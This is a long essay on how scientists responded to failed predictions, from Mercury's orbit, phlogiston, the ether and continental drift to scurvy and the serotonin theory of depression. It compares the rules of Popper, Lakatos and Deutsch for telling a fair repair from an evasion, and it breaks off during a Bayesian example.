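In 1894 Asaph Hall tried changing the law. Newton's force falls as the square of the distance, 1/r². If it falls as 1/r^(2+δ) instead, with δ very small, then the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit advances by about δ/2 of a full turn on every revolution, which is 648,000 × δ arcseconds. Mercury goes round 415 times in a century, so Hall needed

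415 × 648,000 × δ = 43

which gives δ = 0.00000016. Unlike Vulcan, this repair could not be confined to Mercury, because the same δ has to apply to every orbit. Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, gives a different advance on each revolution,

6πGM / (c²a(1 − ε²))

in radians, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius and ε how far it departs from a circle. Because a is in the denominator, Einstein's effect shrinks as orbits get larger, while Hall's depends only on the number of revolutions. The two therefore agree for Mercury and disagree elsewhere:

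| Orbit | Extra advance per century, Hall | Extra advance per century, Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43″ | 43″ |
| Venus | 17″ | 8.6″ |
| Earth | 10″ | 3.8″ |
| Moon round the Earth | about 140″ | about 2″ |

Ernest Brown's 1903 calculations of the Moon's motion refuted Hall without Einstein's theory. The Moon goes round the Earth more than 1,300 times a century, and Brown's calculations ruled out an unexplained 140 arcseconds in its motion.

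In 1906 the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger went back to unseen matter, proposing that dust near the Sun was pulling on Mercury. Dust had an advantage over Vulcan because the sunlight it reflects is visible as the zodiacal light, a faint glow after sunset and before dawn. Seeliger could distribute the dust to fit Mercury's motion and some smaller discrepancies among the other inner planets. But dust heavy enough to move Mercury should also reflect a good deal of sunlight, and the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys concluded from the faintness of the glow that there was far too little dust.

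In 1898 Paul Gerber, a German schoolteacher, proposed a rival explanation based on the idea that gravity travels at the speed of light. It gave the correct advance of Mercury's perihelion, using the same formula Einstein derived in 1915. Seeliger and the physicist Max von Laue later objected that the formula did not follow from Gerber's assumptions.

Einstein's explanation had no number to adjust, since every quantity in it was already known from elsewhere. But he had known about the 43 arcseconds for years and had used them to check his work. In 1913 he and Michele Besso got only 18 from an earlier version of the theory, and that result did not make him abandon it. The more independent test was his prediction that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what a Newtonian calculation gives. At the eclipse of 1919, British astronomers measured 1.98 with one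 telescope in Brazil and 1.61 on the island of Príncipe. A second telescope in Brazil gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value, but they discounted it because its images were out of focus. Later measurements with radio telescopes removed the doubt.

### Phlogiston and the weight of burnt metals

In the early eighteenth century the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl taught that metals and all combustible materials contain a substance called phlogiston, which escapes when they burn. In his theory, a metal heated in air loses its phlogiston and crumbles to a powder, the calx. Heating the calx with charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston, turns it back into metal. The theory explained burning, rusting and smelting with one mechanism.

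If the metal has lost something, the calx should weigh less, but it weighs more. The theory's supporters already knew this. The French physician Jean Rey had described the gain in tin and lead in 1630, before Stahl was born, and had attributed it to air joining the metal. Many chemists did not treat weight as the most important fact about a substance, and they had no agreed explanation of the gain.

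In 1762 Jean Pierre Chardenon, a physician in Dijon, attributed the weight that metals gain on heating to their loss of phlogiston. He compared phlogiston to the corks on a fishing net, which is heavier in the water without them. Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, also of Dijon, showed in careful experiments published in 1772 that one metal after another gains weight on heating, and he defended a similar explanation. At Montpellier, Gabriel-François Venel went further and taught that phlogiston naturally rises, a property later writers called negative weight.

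Buoyancy and negative weight are different claims. A cork has ordinary weight and floats because it displaces a greater weight of water. If phlogiston is only lighter than air, a metal must displace much more air than its calx does. A hundred grams of tin gains about 27 grams when it turns completely to calx, and a litre of air weighs about 1.2 grams, so the tin would have to take up at least 22 litres more than the calx. It actually takes up about 14 millilitres. Negative weight avoids this difficulty but gives phlogiston a property that no other known substance has.

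Only a minority of phlogiston's defenders claimed that it had negative weight, though textbooks often present this as their standard reply. The chemist Friedrich Gren revived the idea in Germany in the 1780s and dropped it after physicists attacked it. More often, defenders accepted that something from the air joins the metal and said that phlogiston leaves at the same time. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan worked this out in detail in 1787. On his account, the departing phlogiston combines with part of the air to make fixed air (carbon dioxide), which the calx absorbs.

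Antoine Lavoisier had by then tested where the extra weight came from. In 1774 he sealed tin in a glass vessel with air, heated it until some of it had turned to calx, and weighed the whole vessel. Its weight had not changed, which ruled out Robert Boyle's explanation from a century earlier, that particles of fire had passed through the glass and added weight to the metal. When Lavoisier broke the seal, air rushed in, and this air weighed about as much as the metal had gained. This is what should happen if the tin had taken up part of the original air, since new air would fill the space it left. Negative weight could also explain the unchanged total, because the phlogiston would still be inside the vessel, but it gave no reason to expect the weight of the incoming air to match the metal's gain.

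Lavoisier also heated mercury for days in a closed volume of air. Fifty cubic inches of air shrank to 42 or 43, and a red calx formed on the metal. When he heated the calx more strongly, it turned back into mercury and gave off 7 or 8 cubic inches of a gas, later called oxygen, in which candles burned brilliantly. He had used no charcoal, so the phlogiston needed to restore the metal had no obvious source, and the gas was not the fixed air that Kirwan said a calx contains. Kirwan could still reply that the mercury recovered its phlogiston from the fixed air and left oxygen behind. But phlogiston now had to enter and leave the metal without being weighed or collected, while oxygen accounted for all the measured changes. Kirwan gave up phlogiston in 1791.

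### The ether and the contraction of moving bodies

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that the ether filled all space. If the Earth moves through it at speed v, then light should take slightly longer to travel a given distance and back along the direction of motion than across it. For an arm of length L, the times are:

along the motion: (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²)

across the motion: (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

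In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along two perpendicular arms and brought them back together. The recombined light forms bright and dark fringes, which shift if one half is delayed relative to the other. Mirrors folded the light's path, giving each arm an effective length L of about 11 metres. The Earth's orbital speed is about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so turning the apparatus through a right angle, which exchanges the roles of the arms, should have shifted the fringes by 0.4 of a fringe. Michelson and Morley reported that the shift was certainly less than a twentieth of this and probably less than a fortieth.

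George FitzGerald in 1889 and Hendrik Lorentz in 1892 independently suggested that bodies moving through the ether shorten in the direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). Replacing L with L√(1 − v²/c²) in the first formula makes it equal to the second, so the theory predicts no shift. The contraction is tiny, about 6 centimetres across the Earth's diameter. Both men kept the ether and replaced the assumption that the arms stay the same length.

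Critics called the contraction hypothesis ad hoc, roughly meaning that it served only to remove the failed prediction. Karl Popper made the best-known charge in 1934, when he said that the hypothesis had no testable consequences. It did have some independent motivation. Physicists already knew from the theory of electricity that the field of a moving charge flattens along its direction of motion. If the forces between molecules behave in the same way, a solid body should settle into a shorter shape. But nobody knew whether they do, and Lorentz admitted that he was assuming it.

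Physicists also found ways to test the contraction. A ruler can't reveal it, because the ruler shrinks too, but when glass is squeezed in one direction, light passes through it at two different speeds. Lord Rayleigh in 1902 and DeWitt Brace in 1904 looked for this double refraction in transparent materials carried along by the Earth and found none. In 1908 Frederick Trouton and Alexander Rankine looked for a change in a wire's electrical resistance as they turned it, and they found none either. By then Lorentz had extended his theory so that forces, masses and measured times also changed with motion, and the extended theory predicted these null results.

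Adolf Grünbaum, who had objected to Quine's claim about auxiliaries, answered Popper in 1959. He argued that the original contraction hypothesis was testable, and that Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had in fact refuted it in 1932. They used an apparatus like Michelson's with one arm longer than the other. If bodies contract and nothing else changes, the difference between the two travel times is

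2(L₁ − L₂) / (c√(1 − v²/c²))

This is zero at any speed if the arms are equal, but depends on v if they are unequal. Since v changes as the Earth spins and orbits the Sun, the fringes from unequal arms should drift over a day and over a year. Kennedy and Thorndike watched for months and found no such drift.

The null result can be explained if moving clocks also run slow by the same factor √(1 − v²/c²). The atoms that emit the light are a kind of clock. If they vibrate more slowly, they emit fewer waves in a given time, which exactly offsets the longer delay. Lorentz's extended theory already included the slowing, and so did Einstein's special relativity of 1905, which needs no ether. In 1938 Herbert Ives and George Stilwell measured the slowing in light from fast-moving hydrogen atoms.

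So Grünbaum was right that the first repair was falsifiable, and Popper accepted the correction. But the experiment that refuted contraction on its own did not refute the ether. Contraction and the slowing of clocks together can explain all these results while keeping an ether at rest. The resulting theory makes the same predictions as special relativity, and the Earth's speed through the ether is as undetectable as the drift of Newton's universe through absolute space.

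### What the independent tests could decide

In all four subjects, matching the original discrepancy was weak evidence for a repair. Hall, Seeliger, Gerber and Einstein could each account for Mercury's 43 arcseconds, and so could a Vulcan of the right mass. A defender who is free to set a planet's mass or the exponent in a law can usually find a value that gives the right answer. The tests that separated the candidates used evidence that the repairs had not been adjusted to fit, such as the Moon's orbit for Hall's repair or results from an apparatus with unequal arms for FitzGerald's.

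Some of those tests took much longer than others. Galle found Neptune in one night, but astronomers looked for Vulcan for about fifty years, because each time they failed to find it, it could have been too small to see or hidden in the Sun's glare. They could exclude it only after working out how bright a body of the necessary mass would have to be. Astronomers also sometimes kept using a theory that had failed a test. Ptolemy's model implied that the Moon's apparent width should double, which it plainly did not, but they used the model for more than a thousand years because it predicted where the Moon would appear in the sky.

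## What follows when the effect is real but the proposed mechanism is wrong?

The lamp on the engineer's box still lit for even sums after she gave up the shaft explanation, so she had no reason to doubt the effect. In real disputes, people find it harder to separate the effect from the mechanism. American geologists of the 1920s had good objections to the proposed causes of continental drift, and many of them also denied that continents move. The Royal Navy had an effective cure for scurvy, but weakened it by trusting a wrong theory of why it worked. Psychiatrists still disagree about how much the failure of a theory of depression matters for the drugs associated with it.

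### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. The coastlines on either side of the Atlantic fit together, and distant continents have similar fossils and rock formations. Geologists had explained the fossils by proposing that land once connected the continents and later sank to become sea floor. But gravity measurements had shown that continental rock floats on denser rock, so the connecting land could not have sunk. Wegener kept the idea that the continents had been connected, but explained their separation by sideways movement.

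Wegener proposed continental drift to explain the fossils, but nobody had seen a continent move, and drift was itself an effect that needed a mechanism. *Drift Mechanisms in the 1920s* describes how he inferred the direction of drift from the position of mountains, which lie mostly on the western edges of continents and on the edges facing the equator. If mountains crumple up at the front of a moving continent, the continents must be drifting west and towards the equator. Wegener suggested that the Earth's rotation pushes them towards the equator and that the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon drags them west. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, he realised that these forces were inadequate, and he wrote in 1929 that "The Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared."

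Harold Jeffreys, who had also argued that there was too little dust near the Sun to move Mercury, calculated that tidal forces were far too weak to move a continent. A rough calculation shows how weak they are. The Moon's sideways pull gives a rock an acceleration *a* of at most about 8 × 10⁻⁷ metres per second squared, less than a ten-millionth of the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose it pulled every part of a continent in the same direction, and the continent had a width W of 5,000 kilometres and a density ρ of 2,800 kilograms per cubic metre. The pressure at the leading edge would be

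ρ × a × W ≈ 11,000 pascals

or about a tenth of atmospheric pressure. Wegener thought that the forces moving the continents also folded the mountains. But the rock under a range 4 kilometres high bears a pressure of about a thousand atmospheres, so the tidal pull is too weak by a factor of roughly ten thousand.

Lecture notes from IASBS, an Iranian institute, record another objection from Jeffreys. Wegener pictured the continents ploughing through the ocean floor, and Jeffreys argued that such a large mass of solid rock would break up before it got far. This objection was more serious because a stronger force would not have answered it. But it applied only if the sea floor stayed in place while the continents moved.

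The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a mechanism that avoided both objections. Radioactive elements heat the Earth's interior, and he argued that this heat drives slow currents in the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust. In his account, the currents rise under the mid-ocean ridges, drag the continents along, and sink at the deep ocean trenches. Critics replied that earthquake waves travel through the mantle as they would through a rigid solid. Holmes answered that rock could be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under a steady force. There was some evidence for this in Scandinavia, which has been rising ever since the ice sheets that weighed it down melted, so the rock beneath must be flowing. Holmes had a known source of heat and a reason to think the mantle could flow, but he had not shown that the currents existed.

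The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, says that the lack of a mechanism does not explain why geologists rejected drift. It is the usual explanation, and Thomas Strom, in *More Myth of Mechanism*, a letter to a science magazine, calls the rejection the most egregious case of mechanistic thinking holding back science. But many geologists read Holmes and thought he had found the cause of drift, yet American opposition continued. Oreskes attributes this opposition partly to ideas about method, since Wegener seemed to have started with a theory and then looked for evidence. American surveyors had also predicted gravity accurately by assuming that differences in density, rather than thickness, keep the crust afloat. They rejected drift because it would have squeezed the crust into different thicknesses.

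Oreskes's strongest evidence is that American geologists accepted the land bridges that Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed in 1933. These narrow bridges, like the isthmus of Panama, had supposedly risen between the continents, let animals cross and then sunk. Oreskes calls this explanation "patently ad hoc", because the only evidence for the bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain. Geologists who demanded independent evidence for a mechanism of drift should have demanded it for the land bridges too.

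The critics were right to reject tidal forces as a cause of drift. Discover's *Continental Drift* counts the objections to Wegener's mechanism among the valid criticisms made at a 1926 conference in New York. But *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes that the papers from that meeting justified rejecting every form of continental movement, and rightly so, because refuting one cause of drift leaves open whether continents drift. Still, without a workable cause, a geologist in 1926 could reasonably have left the question open, since the evidence for drift was indirect and the fossils might have had another explanation. After Holmes proposed his currents, anyone who claimed that movement was physically impossible had to argue against them as well.

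New evidence that continents move came from magnetism. Some rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form, and in the 1950s British geophysicists found that old rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles. At first they could not tell whether the continents or the poles had moved. If only the poles had moved, rocks of the same age on every continent should point to the same pole, but comparisons between India and Australia suggested that the continents had moved.

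The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea, proposing that the sea floor spreads apart at the ridges. Lawrence Morley, and independently Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, worked out how to test this. Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, so spreading sea floor should form parallel stripes, magnetised alternately in opposite directions, on both sides of a ridge. The last full reversal was about 780,000 years ago. If the floor moves away from the ridge at 2 centimetres a year on each side, the stripe formed since then should extend about 16 kilometres each way. By 1966 magnetic surveys of the sea floor had confirmed the pattern, which geologists had no reason to expect from either sinking land bridges or ploughing continents.

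The stripes show that the sea floor spreads, but not what drives it. Oreskes notes that geologists now generally accept mantle convection as the cause. Many think, however, that the plates' cold, heavy edges pull them along as they sink at the trenches, and that this pull matters more than the drag of currents from below. Geologists accepted the movement without having settled what causes it.

### Scurvy and the acidity of lemons

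In 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, gave six remedies to six pairs of sailors with scurvy, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. Sutton (2003), in *Putrid gums and ‘Dead Men’s Cloaths’*, compared Lind's account with the ship's papers. The muster roll conflicts with Lind's account, because it lists almost no sickness until the ship returned to Plymouth that June. Sutton suspects that official culture discouraged recording illness. The trial was also very small. Better evidence came after 1795, when the Navy made lemon juice compulsory on its ships. Its hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 but only two between 1806 and 1810.

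Some physicians had resisted the citrus cure for scurvy for the same reason people usually give for the rejection of continental drift. The U.S. Naval Institute describes how naval surgeons trusted what they had seen citrus do, while classically trained physicians on shore dismissed those observations as anecdotes because they fitted no known theory of disease.

The theory that lemons cure scurvy because they are acidic did become popular. BBC's *James Lind* attributes it to Lind himself, but BlueSci's *Forgotten knowledge* says Lind found that acids alone were not enough. Whatever he believed, one of his pairs had taken dilute sulphuric acid and another had taken vinegar, and neither pair was cured. This was evidence against the acidity theory more than a century before the Navy relied on it.

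In 1860 the Navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to limes from the West Indies. Secular Solstice's speech *Cycles Of Scurvy* describes the motives as "mainly colonial", since the limes came from British plantations. The acidity theory may not have been why the Navy wanted limes, but it made them look like a safe substitute, and even a better one, because people thought limes were more acidic than lemons. It didn't help that people used "lemon" and "lime" loosely for both fruits.

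Fresh lime juice is only about a quarter as effective against scurvy as fresh lemon juice, and the Navy's juice was often not fresh. Suppliers exposed it to air and passed it through copper pipes. Both juices taste sour mainly because of citric acid, which does nothing for scurvy. Vitamin C, which cures scurvy, is a different acid that breaks down in air, and copper speeds this up. Lime juice could therefore lose most of its effect on scurvy and still taste just as sour.

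Few people noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages and sailors rarely went without fresh food for long enough to fall ill. Polar explorers did, and men on the British Arctic Expedition of 1875 developed scurvy after a winter of daily lime juice. The Navy had changed its proven cure because it believed in the wrong mechanism. Anyone who thought the men had been taking the original cure had reason to doubt that it had ever worked.

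Doctors turned to other explanations of scurvy. According to the website of the sailing ship Bark Europa, many came to blame ptomaines, poisons that they believed bacteria produced in badly preserved meat. On Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, which left in 1901, the doctor inspected tins before the men ate from them. Scurvy broke out anyway, and the men recovered on fresh seal meat. The recovery fitted the ptomaine theory, because fresh meat isn't tainted, and a defender could explain the outbreak by supposing that the doctor had missed some bad tins. On Scott's last expedition, a naval surgeon lectured in 1911 in favour of a theory that bacteria cause scurvy by making the blood too acidic, even though doctors had once treated scurvy with acid.

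By then an experiment by two Norwegians, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, had contradicted the tainted-meat theory. In 1907 they reported that guinea pigs fed only on grain or bread developed scurvy, and that fresh cabbage or lemon juice prevented it. The animals had eaten no meat, so tainted meat could not be the cause. Guinea pigs were a lucky choice because, like people and unlike most mammals, they don't make their own vitamin C. Other researchers could now feed them measured amounts of different juices and compare the results, which is how they discovered that lime juice worked poorly. In 1932 researchers in Hungary and the United States identified the substance responsible, which Albert Szent-Györgyi had isolated a few years earlier, and found that it protected guinea pigs on its own.

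A navy with no theory of why fresh lemons and oranges cure scurvy would have had no reason to think that limes would too. But it would still have needed to know whether it could boil the juice or store it for a year. Even lemon juice lost strength when the Navy did these things, as the BBC notes. Anyone who uses a remedy in new conditions has to assume something about why it works, and the Navy relied on the acidity theory in conditions where nothing supported it.

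### Antidepressants and low serotonin

Serotonin is one of the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Jauhar, Cowen and Browning (2023), in *Fifty years on*, trace the idea that depression results from too little of it to the British psychiatrist Alec Coppen in 1967. Much of the early support came from the effects of drugs. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* (2026) reports that in the 1950s doctors saw patients become depressed on reserpine, which depletes serotonin and related chemicals. They later found that drugs with roughly the opposite action relieved depression. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the best-known modern antidepressants, block the transporter that removes serotonin from the gap between cells, so more of it stays there.

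A drug can relieve a condition without reversing its cause. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a shortage of aspirin doesn't cause them. *From Serotonin to Neuroplasticity* (2017) points out that antidepressants raise serotonin between cells quickly, while patients usually take weeks to feel better. That delay is hard to explain if the drugs work simply by correcting a serotonin shortage. Similarly, researchers have successfully edited facts in a language model at places where their own tests had not located those facts.

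In *The serotonin theory of depression*, Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues (2022) set aside the effects of antidepressants and looked for direct evidence of low serotonin. Their umbrella review, a review of existing reviews, also included some large individual studies. They found no convincing evidence that lower serotonin causes depression or even accompanies it. In *A leaky umbrella has little value* (Jauhar, Arnone and colleagues, 2023), thirty-five researchers disputed both the method and the reading of the evidence.

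| Evidence | The 2022 review | The 2023 reply |
|---|---|---|
| Serotonin's breakdown product in spinal fluid | No difference in depression (1,002 people in the largest analysis) | Tryptophan in the blood is more relevant, and is lower in depression |
| Brain scans of serotonin receptors and transporters | Weak, inconsistent reductions, which would suggest more serotonin activity | Some reductions are consistent, and could also mean less activity |
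| Lowering serotonin through diet | No effect on most healthy volunteers | A large drop in mood in some people who have recovered from depression |
| The transporter gene | No link in a study of up to 115,257 people | Single-gene explanations are out of date |

The dietary experiments come closest to testing a cause. The body makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid in food. Researchers give volunteers a drink that contains other amino acids but no tryptophan. In a 2007 meta-analysis that both sides cite, the drink did not clearly lower mood in healthy people without a family history of depression. The average effect was −0.19 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.43 to 0.05). In people who had recovered from depression and were no longer taking medication, the effect was −1.90, with a wide interval (−3.02 to −0.78). Jauhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing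 one possible outlier reduces this effect to −1.06.

Moncrieff (2023), in *Contradictory responses to our review of serotonin and depression*, objects that these studies were small and old, and that most of the patients had taken antidepressants, which may have changed how they responded. She thinks the real test is whether depletion causes depression in people who weren't depressed before, and it doesn't. That refutes the claim that a short-term drop in serotonin is enough to cause depression in anyone, but not the claim that low serotonin contributes to depression in people who are already vulnerable. A larger trial in people who had recovered without ever taking antidepressants would be a better test of the second claim.

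Jauhar and colleagues defend a weaker claim than Coppen's. They argue that serotonin has a role in people vulnerable to depression and that scans suggest "the system is perturbed". This is easier to defend because it rules out less, like the engineer's claim that some mechanism lights the lamp. If weaker binding in a scan can mean either more or less serotonin activity, almost any abnormality would count as a perturbed system.

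The two sides also disagree about who believed the original theory. In Psychiatric Times' *The Serotonin Fixation* (2022), Ronald Pies and George Dawson say that academic psychiatrists never held a simple serotonin theory. Moncrieff and colleagues reply that textbooks still gave it qualified support and that, according to surveys, at least 80 per cent of the public consider a "chemical imbalance" established. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab took a middle position in *Dummies Guide to “The British Professor Leading the Controversial Backlash Against Antidepressants”* (2025), saying that evidence had failed to support the crude theory for decades but that the depletion results still needed an explanation.

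### Do the drugs still work?

Researchers test whether antidepressants help by comparing patients on the drug with patients on a placebo, so none of this is direct evidence about whether they help. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment* (Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018) combined 522 trials, typically eight weeks long, with 116,477 patients in total. All 21 drugs did better than placebo. The odds of a patient's depression score falling by at least half were 1.37 times as high on the weakest drug as on placebo, and 2.13 times as high on the strongest. If 35 patients in 100 improved this much on a placebo, about 42 would on the weakest drug and 53 on the strongest.

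The average difference in scores was 0.30 standard deviations, so a typical patient on a drug did better than about 62 per cent of those on a placebo. Cipriani and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate to very low, and drug companies had funded 78 per cent of the trials. *Placebo effect in the treatment with antidepressants* (2024) questions whether a difference this small matters to patients. In trials submitted to the American regulator, the difference was about 2.5 points on a standard depression scale, below the usual threshold for clinical relevance of 4 to 6. But Wadoo, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in an editorial, *Are antidepressants held to a different standard?*, that the effects are comparable to those of several accepted treatments in general medicine, and that even modest improvements can matter in a long illness.

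Pies and Dawson conclude that the mechanism of SSRIs is irrelevant to whether they are safe and effective. They note that of 18 drugs approved in the United States for multiple sclerosis, 17 have labels that list the mechanism as unknown. Moncrieff thinks the mechanism matters a lot. She suggests that SSRIs may beat placebo by blunting emotions in general, or that patients may notice side effects, guess that they have the real drug, and feel better because they expect to.

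Pies and Dawson are right that the measured difference between drug and placebo stays the same whatever causes it. But a patient might reasonably decide differently about a drug that dulls all emotions than about one that corrects the source of the depression. And if expectation explains the difference, the drug's chemistry contributes little beyond side effects. Moncrieff's alternatives, emotional blunting and expectation, need evidence too, since the failure of the low-serotonin theory doesn't favour either of them over other explanations. If expectation is responsible, the difference should shrink when the placebo has similar side effects. If blunting is responsible, patients whose emotions are more blunted should improve more.

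### Plasticity as a replacement

Many researchers now favour a mechanism based on plasticity, the brain's ability to form and reorganise connections between its cells. *How three different theories of depression converge at inflammation* (2025) traces the idea to the 1990s, when scans showed that the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, was smaller in a group of older women with recurrent depression. In animals, stress slowed the growth of new cells there. *Unveiling the Anti-Inflammatory Effects of Antidepressants* (2025) reviews experiments in which antidepressants increased plasticity and the growth of new cells. New connections take time to form, which would explain why the drugs take weeks to relieve symptoms.

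This may be only a partial swap. *Partners in plasticity* (2026) says serotonin itself drives plasticity, so an SSRI could work through serotonin even if a lack of serotonin never caused the depression. *Serotonin's Role in Mental Health Is More Complex than We Thought* (2026) reports that ketamine and psilocybin also raise levels of BDNF, a protein that promotes plasticity, but it calls the idea "just another hypothesis".

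The new account can keep the results of the drug trials, because researchers measured depression scores without assuming anything about serotonin. Holmes could likewise keep Wegener's fossil evidence, and the discoverers of vitamin C could keep the evidence that lemons cured scurvy. But plasticity gets little credit for explaining the delay before the drugs work, because researchers already knew about the delay when they proposed plasticity. The drugs' effects on plasticity also don't show that poor plasticity causes depression. Inferring the cause from what the drugs do would repeat the mistake made with serotonin. The smaller hippocampus may be a result of the illness rather than a cause, because the same researchers later found that its size was related to how long the women had been depressed.

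Evidence specific to plasticity would be a result that the rival accounts give no reason to expect, like the magnetic stripes or the guinea pigs. Researchers could measure plasticity in patients during treatment and see whether it increases before they recover, and only in those who do. They could also block the change in plasticity, without altering the drug's effects on serotonin and emotional blunting, and see whether the drug stops working. Until one of the mechanisms passes a test like this, doctors can rely on the trials for the first couple of months of treatment, but they can't use an untested mechanism to infer what the drugs do over several years, just as the Navy could not use the acidity of lemons to infer that limes would cure scurvy.

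## What separates a fair replacement from an evasion?

Arthur Holmes replaced Wegener's tidal forces with currents in the mantle. Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis replaced sunken continents with narrow land bridges. Nobody had observed either mechanism, but Holmes had some independent evidence for his, while the only evidence for the bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain. Philosophers have proposed several rules for telling a fair replacement from an evasion, and historical cases like these are a good test of them.

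### Popper's rule about testability

Karl Popper argued in 1934 that scientists may change a hypothesis after a failed prediction only if the change doesn't make the whole theory less testable. The more observations a theory rules out, the more testable it is.

Popper did not think that logic could enforce this. A theory's logical form doesn't show whether it is open to refutation, because that depends on what its defenders do when it is in trouble. Forrester's *Popper vs Conventionalism* collects passages in which Popper admits that a defender can always escape refutation by adding a hypothesis, redefining a word, or calling the experimenter unreliable or even a liar. Popper's answer was to decide never to rescue a theory by such moves. "The only way to avoid conventionalism is by taking a decision," he wrote, referring to the view that the basic laws of science are conventions, which no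 experiment can overturn.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper's example of a fair change was proposing an unseen planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune because astronomers could calculate where to look. His example of an evasion was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that capitalism would destroy itself, starting in the most developed economies. When it survived, they could blame counter-revolutionaries, but they did not specify which actions had saved it or what to expect next.

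Chardenon's idea that phlogiston buoys up a metal meets Popper's requirement that a change be testable, because anyone could compare the volumes of the metal and its calx. The comparison counts against the idea, but a fair change can still be wrong, as the proposed planet Vulcan was. The requirement is also harder to apply than it looks, because someone has to work out a change's consequences to decide whether it is testable, and that can take years. Popper himself wrongly judged the contraction of bodies in the ether to be untestable, and physicists did find ways to test it.

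A more serious problem is that the rule accepts some evasions as fair replacements. The Greek who changed his myth so that Demeter sends the warmth south made it no less testable than before, since it now ruled out winter in both hemispheres at once. But as *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (2024) points out, he could just as well have swapped in another deity.

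### Lakatos's record of progress

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who worked with Popper, judged a whole series of changes, which he called a research programme, instead of a single change. Its researchers keep a hard core of claims, such as Newton's law of gravitation, and adjust a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses around it. The programme is progressive if its new versions predict facts that the old ones did not and observers confirm some of them. Otherwise it is degenerating. Newton's programme progressed when astronomers used it to predict Neptune, which observers then found. It degenerated when astronomers tried to explain Mercury's orbit by proposing an unseen planet and then dust, because neither proposal led to a confirmed prediction.

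Lakatos used "ad hoc" in three senses. A change is ad hoc if it predicts nothing new, as with the unspecified counter-revolutionaries. It is also ad hoc if none of its new predictions have been confirmed. Hall's altered law of gravity had this fault, since its prediction for the Moon failed. Finally, a change can be ad hoc even when its predictions succeed, if it doesn't come from the programme's own ideas about how to proceed. Nothing in Newton's theory suggested an exponent slightly larger than 2, so Hall's law would have been ad hoc in this sense even if it had fitted the Moon.

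Lakatos came to accept his colleague Elie Zahar's proposal that a fact is new for a theory if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, even if everyone already knew it. On this definition, Einstein can get some credit for explaining Mercury's 43 arcseconds, because he had no number to adjust. Whether the plasticity theory gets credit for explaining the delay before antidepressants work depends on whether researchers designed it to explain that delay.

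A degenerating programme can also recover. Holmes's theory of currents had no confirmed new prediction for decades, until the magnetic surveys of the 1960s. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit never requires a scientist to give up. Lakatos replied that people may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit its poor record. This permits much more than Popper's rule, but it still rules out presenting each new repair as a success.

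Other philosophers think that whether a hypothesis is ad hoc depends on when it is judged. According to the survey *Philosophical perspectives on ad hoc hypotheses and the Higgs mechanism* (2013), Adolf Grünbaum holds that an ad hoc hypothesis can later stop being ad hoc if the theory makes the right kind of progress. Kenneth Schaffner counts a hypothesis as ad hoc if nobody can test it independently or it has no independent support at the time. Schaffner's standard separates Holmes's currents from the land bridges without waiting thirty years, since only the currents had independent support.

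### Hard to vary

David Deutsch's criterion concerns the explanation itself more than how it has been changed. In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2015), he calls an explanation bad if it seems not to account for what it should explain, conflicts with other good explanations, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. Land bridges were easy to adapt in this way, because a geologist could put one wherever two shores had the same fossils, then sink it when the fossils diverged. Sea-floor spreading gives much less freedom, because the dates of the magnetic reversals and the speed of spreading together determine how wide each magnetic stripe should be.

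The same standard applies to blaming an auxiliary hypothesis. Deutsch's example is an experiment in which neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light. Physicists could have revised the theory of relativity, but the only good explanation anyone found was a badly attached optical cable. Unlike an unspecified error in the apparatus, a loose cable is something a technician can find and fix.

Deutsch also holds that a failed prediction can't refute an explanation, only make it "problematic", until someone has a good rival. On this view, the engineer refuted the shaft explanation only when she thought of the switches, not when she timed the lamp. This makes the replacement mechanism important, but it seems too lenient to the old one. Brown's figures for the Moon counted heavily against Hall's law in 1903, and it would be odd to call the law merely problematic until Einstein published in 1915.

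An explanation can be hard to vary and still be false, so it also needs evidence about the parts. Carl Craver makes this point by distinguishing how-possibly from how-actually accounts. To move from the first to the second for the lobster, researchers would have to measure a particular animal's synapses. Craver also allows for "how-plausibly" accounts, which are consistent with what people know about the parts, as Holmes's currents were. Proposing a mechanism that is only possible is not evasive. The Navy's mistake with lime juice was to treat such a mechanism as established.

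### The price of flexibility

Bayesians can quantify the advantage of a mechanism that makes risky predictions. Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes, numbered 0 to 9. A rigid mechanism, R, allows only outcome 3. A flexible mechanism, F, has an adjustable part and gives each outcome a probability of 0.1 before the experiment. Each mechanism has a prior probability of 0.5, and the outcome is 3.

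R: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

F: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

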